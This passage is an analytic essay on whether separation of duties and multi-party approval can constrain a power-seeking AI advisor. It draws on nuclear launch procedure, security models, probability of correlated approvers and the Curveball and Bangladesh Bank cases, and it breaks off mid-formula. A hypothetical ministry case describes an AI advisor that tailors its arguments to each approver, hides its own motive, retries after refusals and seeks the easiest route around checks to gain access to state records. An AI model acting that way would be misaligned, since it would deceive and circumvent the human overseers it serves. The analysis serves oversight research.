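# Separation of duties and multi-party approval as limits on what an advisor can achieve

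## What are these safeguards, and why do they matter for an advisor?

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can complete it alone. Banks, armies and software companies use it, along with related rules that require a second signature or key for important actions. These safeguards are meant to keep one dishonest or careless person from doing serious harm.

The same rules have a second use in arguments about artificial intelligence. An *advisor* is a person or AI system that only gives information and recommendations to the people who decide. (An AI system that can send payments or run programs by itself is not an advisor.) An *approver* is a person who must consent before a recommendation takes effect. *Power* is the ability to change the world in line with one's aims, whether directly or through other people's acts, and an advisor can have only the second kind. If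 several approvers must consent to every important recommendation, it seems that even a brilliant advisor with bad aims could achieve little, though this depends a good deal on what the approvers check.

### The main forms

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, sets out rules on separation of duties for federal managers in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells managers to consider separating authority over a transaction, custody of the asset and the accounting for it. In an office that pays suppliers, for example, one employee approves the invoice, a second controls the bank account and a third keeps the ledger. The employee who controls the bank account can still steal, but the theft will lack an approved invoice and will not match the ledger.

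A *two-person rule* requires two authorised people to take part in the same act. A bank applies it when it gives two employees half of a vault's combination each, so that both must be present to open it. US Air Force policy on nuclear weapons also requires each person to know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong.

Banks use a similar safeguard called *maker-checker*, or the four-eyes principle, in which one employee enters a transfer and another confirms it before the money leaves. In *independent review*, someone who did not produce the work examines its substance more closely than a checker would, as when a second programmer reads a change to a company's software before anyone installs it.

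An *approval chain* is a series of approvers, each of whom can stop a proposal. A purchase request, for example, might go from a head of department to a lawyer and then to a finance director. Some systems with several approvers are not chains. Amazon's cloud service lets customers require, say, three approvals from a team of five before a sensitive operation. The operation can then go ahead even if two people refuse, whereas a single refusal would stop it in a chain of five.

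An *audit trail* is a record, kept for later inspection, of who proposed, approved and carried out each action. In a payments system, it typically shows who started a transaction, when, and which files changed as a result. GAO distinguishes preventive controls, which work before an unwanted event, from detective controls, which work after it and whose effectiveness depends on how quickly the problem is corrected. A required signature is preventive, while an audit trail is mostly detective.

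All of these add *friction*, meaning the delay, cost and chance of refusal that approvals add to a plan. When approvers *rubber-stamp* a plan, meaning they approve it without an examination that could have led to refusal, the delay and cost remain but there is no longer a chance of refusal.

### From ledgers to computers

Accountants and bankers developed most of these safeguards over centuries, because their own staff sometimes stole from them. The cheque that needs two signatures is a familiar example. Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure systems, including "separation of privilege", which holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. The paper credits the point to Roger Needham, who made it two years earlier, and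 gives bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples. Once different people or organisations hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects.

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson gave the accountants' version a formal shape in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military models of the time dealt mainly with keeping secrets. A business, they argued, cares more about integrity, which means that nobody corrupts its records by fraud or by mistake. In the Clark–Wilson model nobody edits a protected record directly. A user can change it only by running a program that someone has certified to take the records from one valid state to another, and the system holds a list of which user may run which program on which data. Separation of duty enters as a rule that the person who certifies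 a program must not be the person who runs it. Every such program must also write enough to a log for an inspector to reconstruct what happened. The paper prompted a workshop that October, whose proceedings survive as NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. (NIST is the US standards agency.)

These safeguards are designed to stop an insider who acts directly, such as a clerk who pays himself or a programmer who slips in bad code. NIST's current catalogue of security controls has the same focus. Its entry on two-person control, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, concerns insider threats. Its entry on separation of duties, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, aims to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". Collusion is a widely acknowledged gap. GAO concedes that separation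 cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls, because two or more employees may act together.

Separation of duties divides permissions among people, but an advisor has no permissions to divide and no custody of anything. This does restrict it, since an AI system confined to writing memos cannot itself move a file. But the people who read the memos do have permissions, and they may all act on its recommendation, each using a legitimate permission properly. The result can look like collusion, even though they have agreed on nothing and broken no rule. To counter collusion, NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff, which breaks up partnerships but does much less if every new approver reads the same memo.

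Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read file X, one must check more than O'Hara's present permissions. One must also check whether O'Hara can change the permissions on X, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. Clark and Wilson's answer was to let only the certifier alter the list. If O'Hara is an advisor, one must also check whether O'Hara could talk the certifier into altering it.

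### Genuine orders and wise ones

The best-known two-person rule governs the launch of the Minuteman III, the nuclear missile that the United States keeps in silos in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. The procedure starts with the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, the National Security Council first codified this "sole authority" in 1948. If sensors picked up an attack, according to the Congressional Research Service, the president would confer at once with his defense secretary and top commanders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They would give their assessment and explain the options. The president would choose one, prove his identity with codes that he reportedly carries on a card, and send the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible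 for the weapons.

The order then goes to the launch crews. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how the two officers on duty at Delta One, a launch control centre that is now a historic site, would have carried it out. They would have heard an alarm and then a coded message over a speaker. After authenticating the message, they would have unlocked a small red safe, taken out a key each and strapped themselves into their chairs. The commander would have called out the launch codes character by character while the deputy checked and repeated them. Then both would have turned their keys at the same time. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one officer could not have turned both. Even then, the missiles would not have launched until a second "vote" arrived from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

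Crews today follow the same pattern. Wiese explains in the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button* that each two-person crew must turn a key and three launch switches simultaneously to cast one vote, and that a launch takes votes from two crews. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported on a demonstration in California where two operators went through a long checklist, confirming every step aloud, and then worked the switches in unison with both hands.

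So at least four people must cooperate, and the system is carefully designed to make sure that they act together. Launch crews check an order's *authenticity*, meaning whether it came from the person entitled to send it. The system gives them no opportunity to judge its *merit*, meaning whether it is wise. Wiese notes that if a crew tries to block an authorised launch, other crews can override it. The Air Force's screening programme excludes people who might launch without an order, and also people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

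The president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. His commanders advise him, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that he was part of the "chain of communication" and not the chain of command. Officers are required to follow only legal orders, which leaves them a little room for judgment, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said of the system: "It's not designed to debate the decision." It is set up this way because there is so little time. A missile from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

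These safeguards therefore make it very hard for a rogue officer to start a war, but they would barely hinder an advisor who had persuaded the president, because the order would be genuine and the crews would verify it and carry it out. They would not stop a president's honest mistake either. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say the United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War. If a president had given an order because of one, it would have passed every authenticity check.

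Most offices intend their approvals to be checks of merit. Saltzer and Schroeder called a rule requiring this kind of check a "prescript". Someone must satisfy it before gaining access, which allows for human judgment about whether the access is needed. But a merit check can become an authenticity check without any change to the form. A finance director who signs after confirming only that the right people have signed above her has checked the request's authenticity but not its merit.

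### Two views of the confined advisor

The *any-channel argument* is the claim that a sufficiently capable AI could gain power through any output that reaches people, even text alone. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. In an early version of the argument, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge replied that such confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a minute of the masters' time gives the prisoner nearly two years to think. Within some years of the prisoner's own time, he held, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally" set them free. Because the advice really does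 help, masters who test it will find that it works, and they will miss the side effect that frees the prisoner because they did not think to look for it. They could ignore everything the prisoner sends, but then they would have no reason to keep a prisoner.

A skeptic replies that the advisor is limited less by its thinking than by its need for other people to act. Those people have their own interests, rivalries, legal duties and habits, most of which the advisor did not create and cannot see. A lawyer may refuse because of a case she lost years ago. A budget officer may refuse because the money has run out, and a better memo won't change that. Plans also run into surprises, and an advisor that can only write has to wait for someone to report them and then persuade everyone again. The masters in Vinge's story are a single audience with one decision to make, whereas real institutions contain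 many people who can each refuse. On the skeptic's account, the obstacles multiply with every step a plan requires.

The two sides disagree mainly about why approvers refuse. An advisor that supplies approvers' beliefs about a proposal can influence refusals based on those beliefs, but it has much less influence over refusals based on money, law or rivalry. Vinge offered a thought experiment and no evidence about actual approvers, while the skeptic assumes that approvers pay attention and differ from one another in ways that matter.

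### A ministry and its records

In a hypothetical case, an AI advisor urges a ministry to move all state records, from tax files to land titles, to one supplier. Five approvers must agree. The analyst checks whether the move would work and whether the promised savings are real. The lawyer checks procurement and privacy law, and the budget officer checks the cost. The security officer asks who could read the records or cut off access to them. The minister decides whether the state should do this at all. The supplier's platform runs on the same AI system as the advisor, so the move would make the records accessible to that system.

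The five signatories hold formal authority, the right to decide. Their real authority, or effective control over what is decided, depends partly on who wrote the file in front of them. No one can forge the minister's consent, but the advisor doesn't need to, because it is seeking five genuine signatures.

This chain could limit the advisor by lowering the odds that a proposal is approved. If the minister alone would say yes nine times in ten, and the five together say yes half the time, the chain has reduced the advisor's chance of success, though by less than it appears if the advisor can bring back a revised proposal next year.

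The approval chain could also reduce the advisor's gain. The lawyer might insist on two suppliers, or the security officer might keep the tax files in the ministry's own building. How much this matters depends on how the advisor would use the records. Half of them may be worth half as much to it, or may be enough to make the ministry dependent on the supplier.

Or the chain could slow the gain down. Saltzer and Schroeder's "work factor" compares the effort needed to get round a safeguard with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities. That might be adequate against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second exhausts them in under half a second. Some of the ministry's friction is similarly weak against an AI system. Answering five sets of objections would wear out a human lobbyist but take an AI system very little effort.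 The budget committee, however, meets once a quarter no matter how fast the advisor writes, and between meetings a newspaper may take an interest or a new minister may arrive.

Finally, the chain could deprive the advisor of secrecy, because five people see the plan and a file preserves it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare safeguards that only record a breach to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy cabinet. A thief can still take the papers, but the owner will see the damage and know they are gone. They doubted that this carried over well to computers, where a clever attacker can repair the damage. The ministry's advisor would have nothing to repair, because the file would show an inspector who signed, when, and on what stated grounds, but would include the advisor's own reason for preferring that supplier only if the advisor had chosen to write it down.

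## Do the obstacles multiply across steps?

Each of the five approvers in the ministry can stop the move of the state's records. If each catches most harmful proposals, very few should get past all five. Much of the skeptical case depends on this reasoning. It is sound if the approvers make mistakes independently and the advisor gets few attempts, but neither condition is certain to hold.

### Why a clever advisor might get nowhere

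The skeptical case starts from a distinction between capability and power, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop capability from turning into dangerous power. The usual fear, as they describe it, is that AI systems will gain more power as they become more capable, until people lose control of them. Writers who hold this fear tend to doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they put their hopes in alignment, which means making sure that even a powerful system does not act against human interests.

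Some of their methods come from ordinary engineering. The rule of "least privilege" gives a system only the access its task requires, and a circuit breaker automatically halts an operation that crosses a safety limit. They also count on checks that institutions already apply to important decisions, such as financial controls and safety regulations, which they say create "multiple layers of protection". They expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. They do not want a person to approve everything an AI system does, because they expect that person to start approving things without checking them, or the arrangement to lose out to less safe competitors. The ministry's chain is more selective, since it applies to a rare and very large decision.

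Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions how much power intelligence brings by itself. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. His advantage comes from what other people have discovered and built, and from the banks and communications that let him deal with them. Within a society, money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help a person gain power, and an AI system may have little of any of them. Grace also points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann working on it.

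Her argument is strongest for AI systems somewhat more capable than people. She guesses that such systems would be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with each other, which would make up for some of what they lack. One of her own scenarios, in which AI systems are in much the same position as an advisor, is also awkward for the skeptic. The systems cannot vote, own property or earn wages, but they speak so persuasively that there is a constant risk of people handing them power.

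Stories of AI takeover also tend to skip practical obstacles. Building a new weapon takes factories, raw materials, failed trials and workers who have learned by doing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from its first design to production at scale, and an AI that thought faster than the plane's designers would still have had to wait for parts and test flights. An AI planning a takeover would also have to hide the work from suppliers and staff. If it used a human front man to win followers, it would depend on his loyalty. The ministry's advisor faces milder versions of these problems. Someone must negotiate the contract, clean up decades of land titles and persuade regional offices to hand over their files.

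Any large plan therefore needs many people to cooperate. The skeptic concludes that all of them agreeing is far less likely than any one of them agreeing, but that follows only if their reasons for refusing are independent of one another.

### Five approvers on paper

Suppose that each of the five approvers passes 30% of harmful proposals. Suppose also that their decisions are *independent*, so that knowing how the lawyer decided tells you nothing about how the budget officer will decide. The chance that a harmful proposal passes all five is then

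0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%,

or about one in 400. None of these approvers is especially good, since each misses nearly a third of what they ought to catch. A sixth approver who is no better would bring the figure down to 0.07%. If this were how approvals worked, an institution could make itself very safe by hiring enough mediocre reviewers.

Multiplying 0.3 by itself works only when the decisions are independent. The general rule uses *conditional probability*, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The chance that all five approve is the chance that the first approves, times the chance that the second approves *given that the first did*, times the chance that the third approves given that the first two did, and so on. The later probabilities can be much higher than 30%.

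Suppose one harmful proposal in ten deceives all five approvers, perhaps because they rely on the same false figure in an annex. Each approver still passes 30% of harmful proposals, made up of all the deceptive ones and about 22% of the others, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22 is roughly 0.3. The chain passes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22⁵, or about 10%, of harmful proposals. This is about forty times as many as in the first case, but a manager who tested the approvers one at a time would find them equally reliable in both cases.

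| Approver | Independent: chance of a yes, given earlier yeses | Independent: still alive | One in ten deceives everyone: chance of a yes, given earlier yeses | One in ten deceives everyone: still alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Lawyer | 30% | 9% | 48% | 14% |
| Budget officer | 30% | 2.7% | 76% | 11% |
| Security officer | 30% | 0.81% | 93% | 10.2% |
| Minister | 30% | 0.24% | 98% | 10.0% |

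The minister in the right-hand columns is as careful as the one on the left and does not defer to anybody. She signs 98% of the harmful proposals that reach her because her colleagues have already removed most of the ones she would have caught. Adding approvers to her chain would hardly help. With ten approvers, it would still pass 10% of harmful proposals, while the independent chain would pass about six in a million. No chain can pass a smaller share of harmful proposals than the share that deceives everyone in it, and how large that share is among real approvers is an empirical question.

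### The multiple-stage fallacy

Forecasters have argued for years about the same kind of multiplication. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at best an even chance at each. Six even chances multiply to 1.6%. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%.

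Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who named the fallacy, thinks Silver probably judged the later stages by what he knew about Trump in August, without allowing for what he would learn by then. A candidate who has survived scrutiny and won primaries is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the remaining stages should go up. Yudkowsky believes that even people who know to raise their estimates raise them too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. He adds that forecasters often overlook other routes to the same result.

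Yudkowsky also complains that people dislike giving probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Twenty-four stages at 95% each multiply to only 29%. To reach 90% overall, each stage would need a probability of about 99.6%, which sounds recklessly confident. He warns that a skeptic with a motive will be tempted to list more stages.

His worst example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied probabilities to reach a low estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had estimated the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier ones had gone well. For instance, he had thought that simulating his brain was fairly unlikely to be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would very likely have cheap computers. He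 had left out alternative routes because he knew of none nearly as likely as the main one. He accepted that his first version had given too high a probability to the "other" category, a 75% chance of failure on its own, and he had corrected this in a later version.

A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post showed how hard it is to follow Kaufman's rule. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that did happen, one simple explanation would be that cryonics had become a big and successful industry, which would also reduce most of the later dangers. The list had around thirty estimates, and revising each of them for every such explanation would be daunting.

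Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses use it to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. They estimate the share who get through each step and multiply, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. Another commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, had used it all the time. A website is a favourable case, though, because its owner can estimate each conditional probability by counting how many of the people who reached one page went on to the next. Nobody has such counts for AI advisors that seek power.

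The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about how well people can estimate the later probabilities. The Trump case is only modest evidence on that, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen and the markets' 74% was also a forecast. Still, the gap between 25% and 74% suggests that the stages had a common cause, such as Trump's appeal to voters, that Silver underrated in his calculation.

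The method does not always produce a reassuring answer. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used it in a 2021 report to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause a catastrophe by 2070, which he put at at least 5%. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised the report as well reasoned but thought this estimate was much too low.

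The ministry's list of stages isn't padded, because its rules require five signatures. But the 30% is the kind of middling guess that Yudkowsky distrusts. An able advisor that tailors its case to each approver might raise that figure to 80%, and the chain would then pass a third of its harmful proposals even if the approvers decided independently.

### Trying again, and trying elsewhere

A proposal that fails once can come back. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, give a formula that covers this. The two economists were interested in a project that several separate organisations may consider, as happens loosely in a market economy, where a plan that one firm rejects may find a home at another. If each organisation has *n* levels that must all approve, each level approves with probability *p*, and there are *m* organisations, then the chance that at least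 one of them accepts is

1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵐ.

For the ministry, *m* can stand for the number of separate attempts. If each of five approvers has a 30% chance of passing a harmful proposal, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 independent attempts is about 22%. The advisor would need 285 attempts to have an even chance. If one harmful proposal in ten deceives everyone, the advisor would need only seven.

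An AI system could write 285 proposals quickly, and it might be advising hundreds of ministries and companies at once. These organizations would probably not hear about each other's refusals, so each would judge its proposal afresh.

Within a single ministry the attempts would not be independent. The advisor would learn from each refusal what the lawyer or the security officer objects to, but the approvers would also remember past proposals and might wonder why the same supplier keeps turning up. Suppose each refusal carries a 5% chance that someone becomes suspicious enough to switch the advisor off for good. Then even with unlimited attempts, the advisor would succeed only about 4.6% of the time against five independent approvers. If one harmful proposal in ten deceived everyone, the advisor would succeed about 69% of the time, because a proposal would usually get through before anyone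 became that suspicious. Refusals therefore protect the ministry much better when somebody treats them as evidence about the advisor as well as the proposal.

The advisor may also find a way around the five approvers. For example, a tax agency with its own budget might be able to sign a contract with the supplier after only two approvals. At 30% each, a harmful proposal would get through there 9% of the time, and the 0.24% rate for the ministry's own chain would then matter very little. Kaufman's reply also applies here, since an alternative route matters only if it is reasonably likely to work. Anyone assessing the records' safety should therefore find the easiest route to them before adding a sixth approver to the ministry's chain.

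Trust also changes the figures. Narayanan and Kapoor see early trials on minor tasks as a safeguard, because a system that takes commands too literally or lacks common sense will fail them. These trials would catch a clumsy advisor, but a patient one would pass them by giving good advice, and its record would look the same as an honest advisor's until it made the harmful proposal. If that record raised each approver's rate of approving harmful proposals from 30% to 60%, the chain would pass 7.8% of them, thirty-two times as many as before.

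Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading AI models, and they regard it as an important engineering problem that developers can deal with. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception. The ministry's approvers can do neither if they see only the memos, so they depend on someone else having done that work.

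### What a long chain costs

Approvers also reject good proposals. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure affects the mistakes it makes when its members are fallible. It compares a *hierarchy*, in which a project must win approval at every level, with a *polyarchy*, in which any one member can accept it. Suppose two reviewers each independently approve 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. In a hierarchy, they would accept 81% of the good projects and 9% of the bad, compared with 99% and 51% in a polyarchy.

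Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the comparison to any number of levels. Five approvers who each pass 90% of good proposals will together pass 0.9⁵, or 59%. So the ministry that stops nearly all harmful proposals also rejects 41 of every 100 good ones. The proposals it accepts are very good on average, but citizens go without many useful reforms, and the staff who proposed them may start looking for ways to avoid review.

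The economists point out that whether another approver is worth having depends on how common bad projects are and how much damage they do. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is harmful and the approvers decide independently. Adding a second approver is worthwhile if a harmful proposal does more than about 42 times as much damage as a good one does good. Adding a fifth is worthwhile only if it does more than about 1,100 times as much, because the first four have left few harmful proposals to catch and the fifth still rejects a tenth of the good ones. These figures leave out the fifth approver's salary and the extra delay. Permanent access to a country's tax and land records might do that much damage, but a new contract for office furniture would not.

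A committee can require only some of its members to agree, like the cloud service that accepts three approvals from a team of five. The results below assume the same approvers as before.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Good proposals passed | Harmful proposals passed, if independent | Harmful proposals passed, if one in ten deceives everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 99% | 16% | 17% |
| Four | 92% | 3.1% | 11% |
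| Five | 59% | 0.24% | 10% |

If the approvers are independent, requiring five signatures instead of four cuts the number of harmful proposals that get through by a factor of more than twelve, which may justify losing so many good ones. But if one harmful proposal in ten deceives everyone, the fifth signature stops hardly any more of them and still loses just as many good ones. An institution that doesn't know which case applies to its approvers can't tell whether the fifth signature adds much protection.

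The structure also affects how much work reviewers do. In a hierarchy, each level sees only what the level below has approved, so a harmful proposal reaches 1.4 reviewers on average, if they are independent, and a good one reaches about four. In a committee of five, all five members read every proposal. But reviewing in sequence takes longer, because a good proposal has to wait for each reviewer in turn.

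Sah and Stiglitz argued that, cost aside, enough reviewers in the right arrangement could screen projects perfectly, as long as each reviewer did better than chance. This result applies to reviewers who share the same goals, make independent errors of judgment and tell each other only yes or no. It does not carry over to the ministry if the same memo has misled all five approvers, because no arrangement of them can filter out a proposal that they would all accept. The projects in these models also do not adapt to the reviewers, whereas an advisor can learn what the budget officer likes to see.

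### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves attacked a real chain of checkpoints. They broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and used its credentials to send 35 payment orders, worth about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where it kept an account. The orders went over SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other instructions. Officials later told reporters that the New York Fed at first rejected all 35 because they lacked details of the intermediary banks. The thieves filled in the details and resent the orders.

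This time the New York Fed carried out five of the orders, worth about $101 million, and held back the other thirty, worth about $850 million. Luck seems to have played a large part. Some of the orders named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in the Philippines, and "Jupiter" also appeared on a US sanctions list, which prompted a closer look. One of the five payments, $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, was returned after a bank along the route queried the thieves' misspelling of "foundation" as "fandation". The other four, worth $81 million, reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of the money disappeared through casinos. The authorities there later recovered about $15 million.

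The New York Fed's checks stopped 89% of the money, the query on the Sri Lankan payment saved another 2%, and 8.5% reached the thieves. This is fair evidence for the skeptic. The checkpoints belonged to different organisations looking for different things, so one could catch a mistake that another had missed. But the thieves did not need every order to succeed, and they still got $81 million.

The case is less encouraging about an attacker that learns. The thieves corrected their orders after the first refusal. They also disabled the printer at Bangladesh Bank that produced a paper record of each SWIFT message, which kept the staff from noticing the theft promptly. They did not foresee the checks that hurt them, which were set off by a coincidence of names and a misspelling of "foundation". An AI advisor would be unlikely to make that spelling mistake, and it could read a published sanctions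 list before choosing a bank.

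## Do several approvers fail independently?

A chain of approvers protects an institution less well the more often its members make the same mistake. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* for several checks failing together because they share a source, a tool or a mistaken assumption. For example, a hospital with two backup generators in the same basement can lose both in one flood.

The ministry's five approvers could fail together for any of three reasons, and the file would still show five signatures. They may all rely on the same information, such as a savings estimate that only the advisor has worked out. They may all use the same tool, such as an AI assistant that summarises the file for each of them. Or they may share an assumption, such as that a supplier with a good record must be safe.

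### Curveball

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, US intelligence agencies reported with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Investigators later found none. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) traces the error largely to one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball.

Curveball told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile factories. The service, which later accounts identify as Germany's, questioned him and passed the results to Defense HUMINT, the part of the Pentagon's intelligence agency that handles human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent almost 100 of his reports to other US agencies. CIA analysts based their assessments on them, and in February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council.

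Each organisation checked less than the others supposed. Defense HUMINT saw itself as a "conduit" and left the analysts to judge whether Curveball was believable. The analysts found his story detailed, technically sound and consistent with what they already thought about Iraq. American contractors reproduced the design he had described and it worked, which showed that such a factory could be built but not whether Iraq had built one.

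The October estimate attributed its claim about mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball, three people had mentioned the factories, in one report each. One was a known fabricator. Defense HUMINT had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, so analysts started using it again. Another took back his claim after the war. Agreement among allies was also weaker evidence than it looked, because at least one other foreign service was receiving Curveball's reports.

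In the autumn of 2002 a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the service handling Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative called Curveball "crazy" and worried that he was a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had other sources. At a heated meeting in December, one of his officers argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. A weapons analyst insisted that he was reliable, and the official who had called the meeting looked to her because she knew the case best. The officer said she then went to the CIA's head of operations, who told her to leave the judgment to analysts. He did not recall their meeting. Powell and his staff spent days removing doubtful material from his speech, but the WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone had warned him about Curveball.

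The agencies did have one piece of evidence that did not come from Curveball, satellite images of a wall across the path that his mobile factories supposedly used. Two foreign services had pointed out the wall in 2001. Analysts set this evidence aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. Because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, they took contrary evidence as a sign of more hiding. The images were independent of Curveball, but the analysts interpreted them using a shared assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons, when they should have used the images to test it.

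The most useful independent check would have been to find out whether Curveball had been where he said he was. A small CIA team did this in Baghdad in September 2003, starting with his former boss. The team took two days to conclude that he had made up the whole story, according to a CIA officer's account in SpyTalk. He had left his job by 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began there. Travel records later showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. The CIA finally questioned him in person in March 2004. He couldn't explain the wall, and the agencies recalled all his reports.

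Before the war the United States had no embassy in Iraq and could hardly have visited Curveball's boss, but it could have pushed harder to interview Curveball himself. German intelligence refused access, saying that he would not talk to Americans and, at one stage, that he spoke no English. An American who met him in May 2000 for a medical evaluation noticed that his English was excellent. According to the National Security Archive, the Germans also withheld the original transcripts of his interviews, which might have been enough without a meeting. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* (2005), five senior German intelligence officials said they had warned the Americans that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone make them. The commission thought that CIA leaders should have insisted on access even if it damaged relations with the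 German service.

Curveball probably wanted permanent asylum, and the CIA found no sign that anyone was directing him. He misled several agencies without knowing how they worked or who in them had to be convinced. An advisor that writes the file for all five approvers would have the same advantage of being a shared source, and would also know who the approvers were.

### When people count on the other checks

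The CIA division chief took a warning less seriously because he thought there were other sources. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, described this danger in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which examines whether more guards make nuclear sites safer. He gives three reasons why they may not. Extra guards can introduce new common-cause failures, since each guard is another person who might help a thief from the inside. They can lead to "social shirking", in which people do less because they expect a colleague to do the work. And they can make managers feel safe enough to take bigger risks.

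Three years later the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were preparing to send twelve cruise missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana under the wings of a B-52 bomber. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried real ones. The people who collected the missiles from storage, moved them and loaded them onto the bomber were all supposed to verify what was in them, but none did so properly. A member of the flight crew then inspected the missiles under only one wing, and those carried dummies. The bomber stood overnight at Minot, flew to Barksdale and stood there for hours more before a ground crew noticed the real warheads. They had gone about 36 hours without the special security that nuclear weapons require.

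These crews had different jobs and were not all following one persuasive source. But each acted as though the missiles were harmless, and each handover made the next crew more certain that they were. Another crew with the same belief would probably have added little protection. People found the error when they looked closely at the missiles.

The ministry could have the same problem. The budget officer may assume that the analyst has tested the savings estimate, and the analyst may assume that the budget officer will. Sagan's argument implies that the benefit of adding a sixth approver depends on how the first five respond, not that extra checks always do harm.

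### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

An approver who suspects an AI advisor might ask another AI system for a second opinion. This would help most if the two systems made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether language models do make different mistakes, using several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

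Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even across companies and designs. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An approver who chose these two to get independent opinions could not have told from their names that their wrong answers would match so often.

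Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

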